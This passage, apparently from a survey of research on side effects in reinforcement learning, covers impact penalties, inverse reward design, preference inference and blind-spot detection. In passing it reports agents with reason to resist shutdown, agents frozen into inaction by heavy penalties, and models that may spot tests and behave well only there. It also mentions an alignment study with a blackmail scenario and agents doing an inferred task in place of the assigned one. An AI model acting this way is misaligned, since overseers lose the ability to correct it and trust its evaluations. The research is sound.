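The weight can also be too large. Many versions of the penalty apply to reversible changes too, so they penalise delivering the box. If that adds a penalty of 0.1β on either route, the short route scores 5 − 0.6β, the long route scores 2 − 0.1β, and a robot that never moves scores 0. The long route is then best only for β between 6 and 20, and above 20 the robot stays where it is.

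The relative reachability penalty grows more slowly as damage accumulates. In a room with many vases, breaking k of them makes a fraction 1 − 1/2ᵏ of all states unreachable. The first vase adds 0.5 to the measure, the second 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001. With β at 7, a robot that had already broken nine vases would break the tenth to gain a hundredth of a point. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback.

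### Bad incentives from the baseline

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and measures in small grid worlds. For each combination, they tried eight values of the penalty weight β and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted, so a poor choice of β doesn't explain the failures.

In one grid, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent has to reach a goal square, and touching the dish doesn't get it there any faster. Under the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both led the agent to take the dish off the belt. Once the person eats the sushi, the agent loses access to every state that contains it, so the agent can reduce its penalty by stopping the meal, which is called interference. The two inaction baselines avoided interference because the person also eats the sushi when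 the agent does nothing.

The inaction baseline has a different fault. In another grid, a vase rides on the belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Had the agent done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. If that deviation is 0.1, β is 10 and 15 steps remain, leaving the vase safe would incur a penalty of 15 points. The agent can avoid most of this penalty by collecting its 50 points and putting the vase back on the belt. Several versions of the penalty produced this behaviour, which researchers call offsetting.

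The stepwise baseline removes the incentive, because the agent is penalised once for each change, when it makes the change, and can't recover the penalty later. But it can miss delayed effects. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling in the next step's baseline, so the robot isn't penalised when the vase lands. The usual fix is to simulate what would happen after each action if the agent then did nothing, and to penalise the predicted damage immediately.

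*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where that fix fails. An agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. Suppose the agent loses 4 points for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, and would lose 1 point for the step needed to close it. Closing the door doesn't restore the 4 points, so the agent leaves it open. With the inaction baseline, the agent loses the 4 points only if the vase breaks, so it closes the door.

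So an agent should undo the opening of the door but not the rescue of the vase, because the rescue is the purpose of the task and opening the door is only a means. The 2020 paper recommends the inaction baseline with a task reward that the agent keeps earning as long as the vase is safe. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, regard the problem as unsolved. They object that a reward large enough to prevent undoing may also be large enough to make side effects worthwhile. Some tasks also have no clear finished state, and an agent that keeps earning reward after the task has a reason to resist being switched off.

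Both inaction baselines also depend on inaction being harmless. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, add that such an agent might conclude that the least disruptive choice is to stop steering.

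Lindner and colleagues describe a further problem in environments where small actions have large, unpredictable consequences. Almost any action there makes the world very different from the baseline, in harmless details as well as harmful ones. Penalising these differences heavily stops the agent from acting, but a lighter penalty lets real damage through. Better prediction makes the problem worse, because the agent foresees more of the harmless differences.

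### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

The 2020 paper starts from a reason for caring about side effects, which is that somebody may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. It adds a reward for being able to do so:

β · D(s) · Σ F(i) Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and Vᵢ(s) is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to complete that task from state s. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then. Each future task is to reach a particular state, and all states are equally likely. A robot that breaks the vase gives up the reward for every future task that needs it intact.

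This reward by itself causes interference, because tasks involving sushi are possible only if nobody eats it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the agent with an imaginary one that did nothing during the current task. If the real agent needs N steps for a future task and the imaginary one needs M, the task's value becomes γ to the power of the larger number. If the sushi would have been eaten anyway, the imaginary agent can never complete the task, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it. They proved that in a predictable environment, an agent with no current task then does best by following the baseline of doing nothing. In such environments, the method gives the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline.

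The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per run. In the last two grids, the agent collects coins and can do so faster by pushing boxes into places it cannot retrieve them from.

| Added reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
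| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with baseline, estimated by a network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding the ability to return to the start fails whenever the task requires an irreversible step, such as collecting a coin. After that step, the agent can no longer return to the start, so further irreversible steps don't reduce its reward. The exact calculation of future tasks ran out of memory with only three boxes, and about one box per run still got stuck when a network replaced it.

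### SafeLife

SafeLife is a larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies at each step depending on how many of its neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent moves around the grid and earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red cells. Green patterns don't affect the score, but they are fragile and often in the agent's way.

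The safety score compares the green cells at the end of a run with those that would have been there if the agent had never acted. Wainwright and Eckersley insist that no training penalty may single out green cells. An agent trained to protect them specifically would pass the test without learning to avoid side effects in general.

Turner and colleagues trained agents on four SafeLife tasks, usually for five million steps and on sets of eight randomly generated levels. The table compares AUP with PPO, the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

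| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with cells that appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

These reductions are substantial for a penalty defined without reference to green cells. Surprisingly, the penalty sometimes raised the reward. Turner and colleagues suspect that it happened to guide the agent towards useful behaviour during learning.

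A cruder method penalised the agent for every cell that differed from its starting value. It caused fewer side effects than AUP on two of the tasks, but got less reward on all four. Where new cells appeared at random, the agent usually got no reward and wandered about, probably because comparing cells with their starting values also penalises the agent for changes it did not cause.

The agents in the table were tested on the levels they had trained on. In a separate experiment on the first task, every run used a new level, and AUP still caused fewer side effects than PPO. But the results depended on the weight λ, which had a standard final value of 0.1. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

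### What the penalty leaves out

The penalty still depends on data. Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary goal, which they produced in three steps:

1. An agent acted at random for 100,000 steps and recorded what it saw. The software shrank each image and kept only its brightness.
2. A network learned to compress each image into one number from which it could roughly reconstruct the image. That number became the auxiliary reward.
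3. A second network spent a million steps learning how much of this reward the agent could collect after each action.

The penalty is the difference between the second network's estimates for acting and for doing nothing. The agent is therefore penalised for destroying a green pattern only if doing so changes the second network's estimate. The penalty can miss a pattern if random exploration never came near it, or if the compression lost it. Turner and colleagues also note that the penalty may miss effects far from the agent.

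They suggest that a penalty based on one arbitrary goal worked because destroying patterns makes many goals harder to achieve. However, penalties based on four or eight goals did worse. This result surprised them, and their explanation does not predict it.

If the auxiliary goals cover too little, the penalty for breaking the vase may be no larger than the penalty for delivering the box. Suppose the robot has ten such goals and only one involves the vase. The penalty for breaking it is then 0.1λ instead of 0.5λ, and the penalty for delivering the box is still 0.1λ.

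- Short route: 5 − 0.2λ
- Long route: 2 − 0.1λ
- Staying put: 0

The long route scores higher than the short one, which breaks the vase, only if the penalty weight λ is above 30. But staying put scores higher than the long route once λ is above 20, so no weight makes the long route best. The robot breaks the vase when λ is below 25 and does nothing when λ is above 25. If none of the goals involves the vase, breaking it adds no penalty at any weight.

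Relative reachability has a similar weakness when the agent learns it from experience. In the 2018 experiments, the algorithm began by treating all states as unreachable from one another and added connections as the agent discovered them. A state the agent has never encountered counts as unreachable both before and after an action, so losing access to it adds nothing to the penalty.

An impact penalty can protect things that nobody listed, but only if they affect the states, goals or features that the software uses to compute the penalty. Anything else, such as breakage that an encoder no longer represents, is still an omitted attribute in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sense.

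### Harm to others instead of change

Some researchers think penalising change is the wrong aim. Change can be good, bad or neutral, and Lindner and colleagues argue that a measure of deviation can't distinguish these without some notion of value. With β at 7, the delivery robot loses 3.5 points for breaking the vase, whether the vase's owner values it at 1 or at 1,000. The robot therefore wastes three steps to save a vase valued at 1, and it would break one valued at 1,000 to gain 4 points.

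Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, propose rewarding the agent for what its actions do to others. Reachability, AUP and future-task rewards all measure what the agent itself could still do. In the new proposal, the agent finishes its task in some state s, other agents then act, and the final reward includes

α Σ P(V) V(s)

Each V is a value function that gives the return somebody could expect from state s onwards, P(V) is its probability, and α is a "caring coefficient". The full formula also discounts this term. If α is 1 and the owner values the vase at v, the long route is worth 2 + v and the short route is worth 5. The robot spares the vase whenever v is above 3, which is exactly when the owner would want it to.

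In one experiment, two agents share a workshop with a single key, and each needs the key to make a box. The second agent follows a fixed routine.

| Caring coefficient | What the first agent does | First agent's return | Second agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 |

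The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key, but the second would lose 90 without it, so a coefficient above 1/90 is enough to make the first agent return it. A penalty on the first agent's own lost options might not have had this effect, because an agent that leaves with the key still has it.

A considerate agent may also change the world more than an indifferent one. In another example, somebody loses 20 points whenever anyone walks through their garden. The agent walks round the garden if its coefficient for the owner is 1, but if the coefficient is 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer path as well. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also describe a version that replaces V(s) with the smaller of V(s) and its value in the starting state, so that the agent is never rewarded for leaving others better off than they were at the start.

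*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also objects that AUP and future-task rewards protect only the agent's own options. It proposes instead to make acceptable treatment of the affected party a constraint on how the agent pursues its task.

These proposals address the objection about value but still need information about the people affected. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume that the agent has a realistic set of value functions and do not explain how to obtain one. The agent ignores effects on anyone whose value function is missing from the set. People's returns may also be on different scales, which makes the coefficients hard to choose, and in some cases the agent can avoid the penalty for harm by never finishing its task.

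### Use with language-model agents

Researchers have done little to apply these penalties to language-model agents. The closest example from 2025 or 2026, Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), adapts the AUP formula to choose among a model's candidate actions rather than to train the model. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from smaller models, and the penalty grows as an action's scores move away from those of a cautious alternative. In a text adventure game, this cut the rate of avoidable ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. But each smaller model in the game scored actions on a topic chosen in advance, such as harm or honesty, so the game did not test whether a penalty can catch problems that nobody had listed. A coding test came closer, because Overman and Bayati asked the smaller models to flag anything suspicious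 without telling them what flaws to expect. The method let through fewer patches with planted vulnerabilities, but it also solved fewer tasks.

Other recent work penalises listed actions. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on command-line tasks, deducting reward whenever a program detected a destructive command or another forbidden act. Violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per run. The model completed about 10% of tasks, compared with 12% without the deductions, but this difference is within the variation between training runs. In a separate test with the penalty but no task reward, success fell to zero every time, much as a heavy impact penalty stops a SafeLife agent from moving. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses hand-set deductions for faults such as creating the same item twice.

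Some systems assess reversibility when the agent is about to act. *POLAR* (2026) scores each tool call by how well other calls could undo it. A call with an exact inverse gets the full score, a call whose effects the agent can only partly compensate for gets a lower score, and a call that permanently uses something up or affects the outside world gets 0. These scores resemble reachability measures, but they rely on annotations of what each tool does. Tool providers can also label a tool as destructive, though Kovalenko and Redchych point out that the standard for these labels treats them as advisory.

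*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends that graders separately check the whole run for unrequested effects, such as an extra item in a shopping cart, because a scoring guide written beforehand cannot list them all. This is close to the original aim of an impact penalty, but it relies on the grader to recognise what the user did not ask for.

A small calculation suggests that a penalty on change could also help in training. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for sending three payment requests and loses c for every request it sends, because it cannot unsend them. The correct run scores 1 − 3c, a run with a duplicate scores 1 − 4c, and doing nothing scores 0. Any c between 0 and 1/3 ranks the correct run first, without a rule about duplicates. But the penalty would have to count requests individually. If it compared only the set of people who received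 a request, as the original AppWorld test did, the duplicate would again add no penalty.

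## Treating omissions as uncertainty and searching for gaps

The delivery robot's reward has no term for a broken vase, which is the same as giving breakage a value of zero. But a designer who never thought about vases would write the same reward as one who doesn't care about them. The robot could instead treat the missing value as unknown, and then act cautiously, look for evidence or ask somebody.

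### The stated reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the reward a designer writes down as evidence about the reward the designer really wants. They assume that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environments, so their choice of reward is not evidence about anything those environments did not contain.

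The robot reasons in four steps:

1. It works out how it would behave in training if it maximised the stated reward.
2. For each candidate true reward, it scores that behaviour, along with the behaviour that other stated rewards would have produced.
3. It raises the probability of the candidates under which the designer's choice was a good one.
4. In a new environment, it plans with all the candidates that are still plausible.

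For a given true reward, the probability that the designer picks a particular stated reward is proportional to

exp(β · V)

where V is the average true reward of the resulting behaviour in training, and β measures how reliably the designer picks good rewards.

Suppose the designer can choose between the robot's original reward and one that also subtracts 10 for a broken vase. The robot initially believes there is a 20% chance that the true reward subtracts 10 for a broken vase and an 80% chance that it subtracts nothing. The designer picks the original reward, and β is 1.

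If the training rooms had no vases, both stated rewards would lead the robot down the short route, which is worth 5 under either candidate. The designer therefore had no reason to prefer one stated reward to the other, so the probability that breakage carries a penalty of 10 stays at 20%.

The result is very different if every training room had a vase on the short route:

| True cost of a broken vase | Value of short route (original reward) | Value of long route (reward with vase term) | Chance of picking the original reward |
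|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 95% |
| 10 | −5 | 2 | 0.09% |

The probability that breakage carries a penalty of 10 now falls from 20% to about 0.02%. This drop is justified only if the designer was paying attention when vases broke and accepted it. Inverse reward design therefore helps with things that were absent from training, but if something was present and the designer overlooked it, the method can make the robot more confident that it doesn't matter.

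Now the robot enters a new room with a vase on the short route. With a 20% chance of a penalty of 10, that route is worth 3 on average, so a robot that maximises the average still breaks the vase. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging amounts to planning with a single mean reward, which ignores the uncertainty. Their robot samples plausible rewards and picks the path with the best worst case. The worst case is −5 for the short route and 2 for the long route, so the robot takes the long route. This approach resembles pessimism about poorly covered actions, except that the uncertainty is about what people want.

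The robot can also consider rewards that the designer could not have written. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the set of possible true rewards can differ from the set the designer chose from, so the former can include a penalty for something the designer had no term for.

### Lava, gold and a reference point

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a grid where a robot has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, which the designer had not considered. The robot crossed lava more often when it took the stated reward literally than when it treated the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted.

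In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector. Each kind of terrain produced 50 noisy sensor readings, and the designer fitted a reward to 1,000 samples of familiar terrain. The cautious robot still avoided lava, because some of the rewards that explained the training behaviour gave lava's readings a low value. Both robots did worse when the designer based the reward on a classifier that had labels only for dirt, grass and target, and so sometimes labelled lava as the target.

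In another version, two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training, much as the vase always stands on a rug. On the test map, some squares registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The cautious robot went to a target that registered as one on both sensors.

Worst-case planning needs a reference point, though. Suppose the robot must choose between a tiled corridor and a carpeted one, both new to it, and carpet may be 1 point better or worse than tile. If it scores tile as 0, the worst case for carpet is −1, so it takes the tiled corridor, but it would take the carpeted one if it scored carpet as 0. Using the starting state as the reference gives an uncertain robot a reason to stay where it is. In a preliminary comparison, the average features of the training runs worked best as a reference, probably because the test maps resembled the training map.

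Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, so they expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important. The method also has to solve a planning problem many times, and it can't protect the vase if none of the candidate rewards depends on vases.

### What a lived-in room reveals

The environment may already contain some evidence about the missing value. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. If a fragile vase is still intact in the middle of a busy room, the people there have probably been walking round it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the similar example of a pristine carpet beside a paved path.

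The robot considers rewards that a resident might have had. For each one, it adds up the probabilities of all the past behaviour that could have led to the room's present state. It then favours the rewards that make that state most likely.

For example, suppose a resident has crossed the room 10 times. A resident who doesn't care about the vase would break it on 30% of crossings, and one who does would break it on 1%. The chance that the vase is still intact is 2.8% in the first case and 90% in the second. If the robot began with even odds, it should now assign a 97% probability to the resident caring. After a single crossing, that probability would be only 59%. If the vase stands in a corner where nobody walks, it survives either way, so the robot learns nothing about whether the resident cares.

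Shah and colleagues compared this method with two impact penalties in small grid worlds, where the stated reward left out something the resident wanted.

| Test | Stated reward only | Penalty for changed features | Relative reachability | Inference from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to a door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train moving on a track | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
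| Apples to harvest | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train that needs a battery | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from the resident's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The penalty for changed features led the robot to break the train immediately, since a broken train stays in one place. In the battery test, both penalties counted using up a battery as damage. The new method inferred that the resident wanted the train to run, because one battery was gone and the train was still running. It also inferred that the resident disliked batteries, because the state of the room was consistent with either preference.

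The last row is the same case as the vase in the corner. The method succeeded there when the robot did not know where the resident had started, because some possible starting points would have taken the resident past the vase.

The robot also has to assume how long people have been acting. It learns little if it assumes too short a time. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid, but it underestimates what people are trying to achieve. For example, if it assumes people had 100 steps to pick apples and they picked only two, it infers that they have little interest in apples.

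A more basic limit is that people value some things they did nothing to bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which is there in spite of human activity. The inferred reward also tends to favour leaving the room as it is, which conflicts with almost any task. A robot may also carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one it was given.

These experiments gave the robot hand-written features and exact knowledge of how the world works. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned networks that simulate past actions backwards. In a physics simulator, the algorithm could reproduce a particular skill from a single state sampled from an expert's behaviour. This is a big advance on the grid experiments, but the state came from an expert performing one skill, whereas a real room reflects many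 people's habits and accidents.

### Blind spots

When neither the reward nor the room shows the robot what to do, it can ask, but it has to know when. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) studied agents that cannot tell important situations apart. For example, a car trained in a simulator without ambulances may not distinguish a road with an ambulance from one without. The researchers call what the agent perceives a blind spot if it matches at least one real situation in which the agent's action would be unacceptable.

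More training cannot produce the right action for both roads, but the car can learn to ask for help on those roads. The same is true of the delivery robot whose encoder merged rooms with and without a vase. Telling those rooms apart would have raised its average return by 0.7 points, so asking a person before every delivery is worthwhile if each question lowers the return by less than that.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues' agent learns where its blind spots are from an overseer who perceives the full situation. One objection is enough to mark a situation as a blind spot, but no number of approvals can rule one out, because situations that look the same to the agent may differ. If the overseer only demonstrates the task, a difference between the overseer's action and the agent's is weaker evidence, since both may be fine. An algorithm estimates how reliable each kind of label is, and a classifier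 then predicts blind spots in situations the agent has not visited.

The researchers tested this on two simple games. In a version of Flappy Bird, the agent flies through gaps between pipes. Flying high near copper pipes is dangerous, but the agent can't see that some pipes are copper. The table gives results with a lenient overseer, who objects only to serious mistakes.

| When the agent asks for help | Reward | Share of decisions on which it asks |
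|---|---|---|
| Never | −316 | 0% |
| Blind spots learned from demonstrations | −186 | 23% |
| Blind spots learned from demonstrations, with the overseer reviewing each difference | −373 | 5% |
| Blind spots learned from corrections | −125 | 14% |
| Always | 13 | 100% |

Corrections worked best because the overseer watched the agent act and stepped in when it went wrong. A skilled demonstrator stays away from danger, so demonstrations show little about what to do near it. Reviewing the differences made matters worse because the overseer approved the agent's early actions as harmless, so the agent didn't ask for help and went on to fly high past the copper pipes.

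Even with corrections, the agent did much worse than one that always asked. The method also works only if blind spots correlate with something the agent can perceive. For example, an agent that can't recognise an ambulance may still learn to ask when it sees a large vehicle.

### Learning what people mind

An agent may instead detect the effect but lack the information that people object to it. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) consider a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it. Their robot gathers feedback after deployment, trains a model to predict the penalty in other situations, and plans again.

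The method plans with a "slack", a limit on how much task reward it may give up to avoid side effects. The long route earns the delivery robot 3 fewer points, so with a slack of 3 it can go round the vase. With a slack of 2 it takes the short route, even if feedback has taught it that the vase is worth 1,000 points. The slack guarantees a minimum level of task performance, but it makes the method unsuitable for preventing serious harm, as Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge in their earlier survey.

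The form of the feedback affects what the robot learns. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) set a penalty of 5 for breaking a vase on carpet and 10 for breaking one on a hard floor. If a person simply disapproves of an action, the robot assigns it a penalty of 10. If a person corrects an action, the robot treats every action except the correction as unacceptable, which can make it more cautious than the person intended.

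Their system groups similar situations and asks the person for feedback more often in the groups where recent answers differed most from its predictions. It chooses among formats such as approval, ranking, correction and demonstration based on how informative each has been, how much effort it takes, and how likely the person is to respond. In four simulated tasks, this kept side effects at least as low as the alternative ways of choosing questions did.

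Corrections were the most effective single format, but they require somebody to watch the robot constantly. Approvals needed many more answers. Combining formats usually helped, although the best order varied by task. Demonstrations worked better before corrections when the robot was pushing a box, and after them when it was avoiding vases.

Avoiding side effects also made the tasks slower. In the vase task, the average cost of reaching the goal rose from 36 to 63, compared with 54 for a robot that knew the true penalties from the start. About a third of the increase therefore came from imperfect learning. Software simulated all the human feedback for this task. Anand and Saisubramanian also assume that feedback is immediate and accurate, which real feedback often isn't.

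Sometimes it is easier to move a vase out of a robot's way than to change how the robot behaves. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) have a person make small changes to the surroundings so that the robot's usual behaviour does less damage. This works even if the robot can't represent the side effect, but somebody has to notice the problem first and be able to change the surroundings.

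### Sending a policy to find errors

Waiting for someone to notice a problem is slow, and ordinary use may rarely reach the cases a system gets wrong. The audit of AppWorld and WorkArena searched for gaps by editing correct runs. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) automates a similar search for agents that train inside a learned simulator.

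Developers usually train such a simulator to be accurate on average, which can hide a large error in a rarely visited place such as the pantry. If the simulator wrongly shows the pantry as a safe shortcut, an agent trained in that simulator will take the shortcut every time.

Dann and colleagues therefore train a second policy whose reward is the simulator's error. The method repeats a loop:

1. A network called a critic learns to tell real results from simulated ones, which gives an estimate of the error for each situation and action.
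2. The policy learns to reach the places where the estimated error is high, and collects real data there.
3. The simulator learns from the new data, and the loop begins again with whatever errors are left.

In the pantry example, this policy would go to the pantry on every run until the simulator modeled it correctly. Dann and colleagues prove that the total error such a policy can collect limits the simulator's error in the value of any policy. The limit also depends on how sharply values change between similar situations.

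They first tested simulators on five control tasks with data that underrepresented difficult regions, such as the moment when a robot's foot hits the ground. In those regions, a simulator trained in the usual way had 1.55 to 2.20 times the error of one trained with the new method. On the pendulum task, the new method reduced error in the difficult region from 0.178 to 0.081, but average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076 because the simulator became less accurate elsewhere. The ordinary simulator received only the original biased data, so part of the improvement may come from the new data the other simulator received.

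A second test was fairer because both methods collected a million steps in the target environment. The ordinary method used a policy that sought task reward. The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside each method's simulator. Policies from the error-seeking method came close to the best possible return in all four tasks, while those from the ordinary method failed in three.

This is good evidence that looking for errors can be more useful than collecting whatever data the task produces. But the "real" environments were also physics simulations, where mistakes do no harm. A real robot that learned about vases this way might break many of them. The method is also meant to correct only errors that affect the reward, so the simulator could omit a vase that the reward leaves out, as a value-equivalent model could.

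### Broadening the training data

Developers can also try to make training cover more of the world before anything goes wrong. For a language model, this might mean adding rare, high-stakes decisions, such as whether to evade human control, in many different contexts. Developers would then train the model on these decisions directly instead of hoping that good behaviour on small tasks carries over. The CoinRun results give this idea some support, since moving the coin in only 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure.

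But broader data help only if the training signal scores the new cases correctly. The delivery robot started breaking vases once its log included runs along the short route, while its reward still didn't account for vases. A capable model may also recognise artificial scenarios as tests and learn to behave well only in those. Somebody also still has to think of the cases, or of a process that generates them.

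In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of one cheap way to broaden the data. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents, including invented news articles and stories, in which an AI faces a choice and acts well. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents in which the AI acts badly, and a third copy did not get this training. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

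On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copy with the "good" documents scored highest and the copy with the "bad" ones scored lowest, as expected. On most tests based on realistic conversations, these two copies scored similarly, and both did at least as well as the copy with no documents. The clear exceptions were a blackmail scenario, where the good documents led to better results, and a test of concern for human well-being, where the bad ones did. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

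OpenAI suggests that training on stories about alignment may have made the topic more prominent for the model, however the stories ended. The result is fairly strong evidence against relying on this set of stories, at least for a model of this size. It is much weaker evidence against broader training, because the documents described other AIs' choices and the model received no reward for making such choices itself. Anthropic's added alignment environments did reward a model's own behaviour, and they reduced biased reasoning in simulated tests.

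### Caution, questions and shared gaps

Caution can lose more points than it saves. Suppose the delivery robot meets 20 unfamiliar kinds of object 50 times each, always on the short route, and people care about only two of the kinds, at 10 points per breakage. A robot that goes around every object loses 3 points each time, or 3,000 in total. A robot that ignores them all does 1,000 points of damage. Avoiding everything makes sense only if the possible harm is much greater. At 1,000 points per breakage, for example, ignoring the objects would do 100,000 points of damage.

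Asking about each kind once and remembering the answer would take 20 questions and 100 detours, which would lose the robot 300 points. This is better than ignoring the objects as long as the penalty for each question is less than 35 points. But the robot has to be able to tell the kinds apart. If a glass vase and a plastic one look the same to it, it will apply the answer about one to both.

It also relies on people to give good answers. In their survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that feedback can be late or biased, and that a robot and a person may describe the same situation in different terms. Constant supervision is also tiring, and the robot may mistake a supervisor's inattention for approval.

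A gap is harder to find when the overseer shares it with the system. In the Flappy Bird experiment, the simulated overseer could see which pipes were copper. If it hadn't been able to, it would have approved of flying high past them, and more feedback would only have made the agent more confident. Similarly, a designer who can't see a gas leak won't correct a robot for causing one, and residents who don't know about the leak leave no sign in the room that they would mind.

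Measuring what happens, as the error-seeking policy does, can reveal some of these gaps, but only for things the sensors record. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that the overseer could be another machine with different sensors instead of a person. For example, a camera can detect colours that a laser scanner misses, while the scanner is better at measuring shape. Such an overseer is useful to the extent that its blind spots differ from those of the system it checks.
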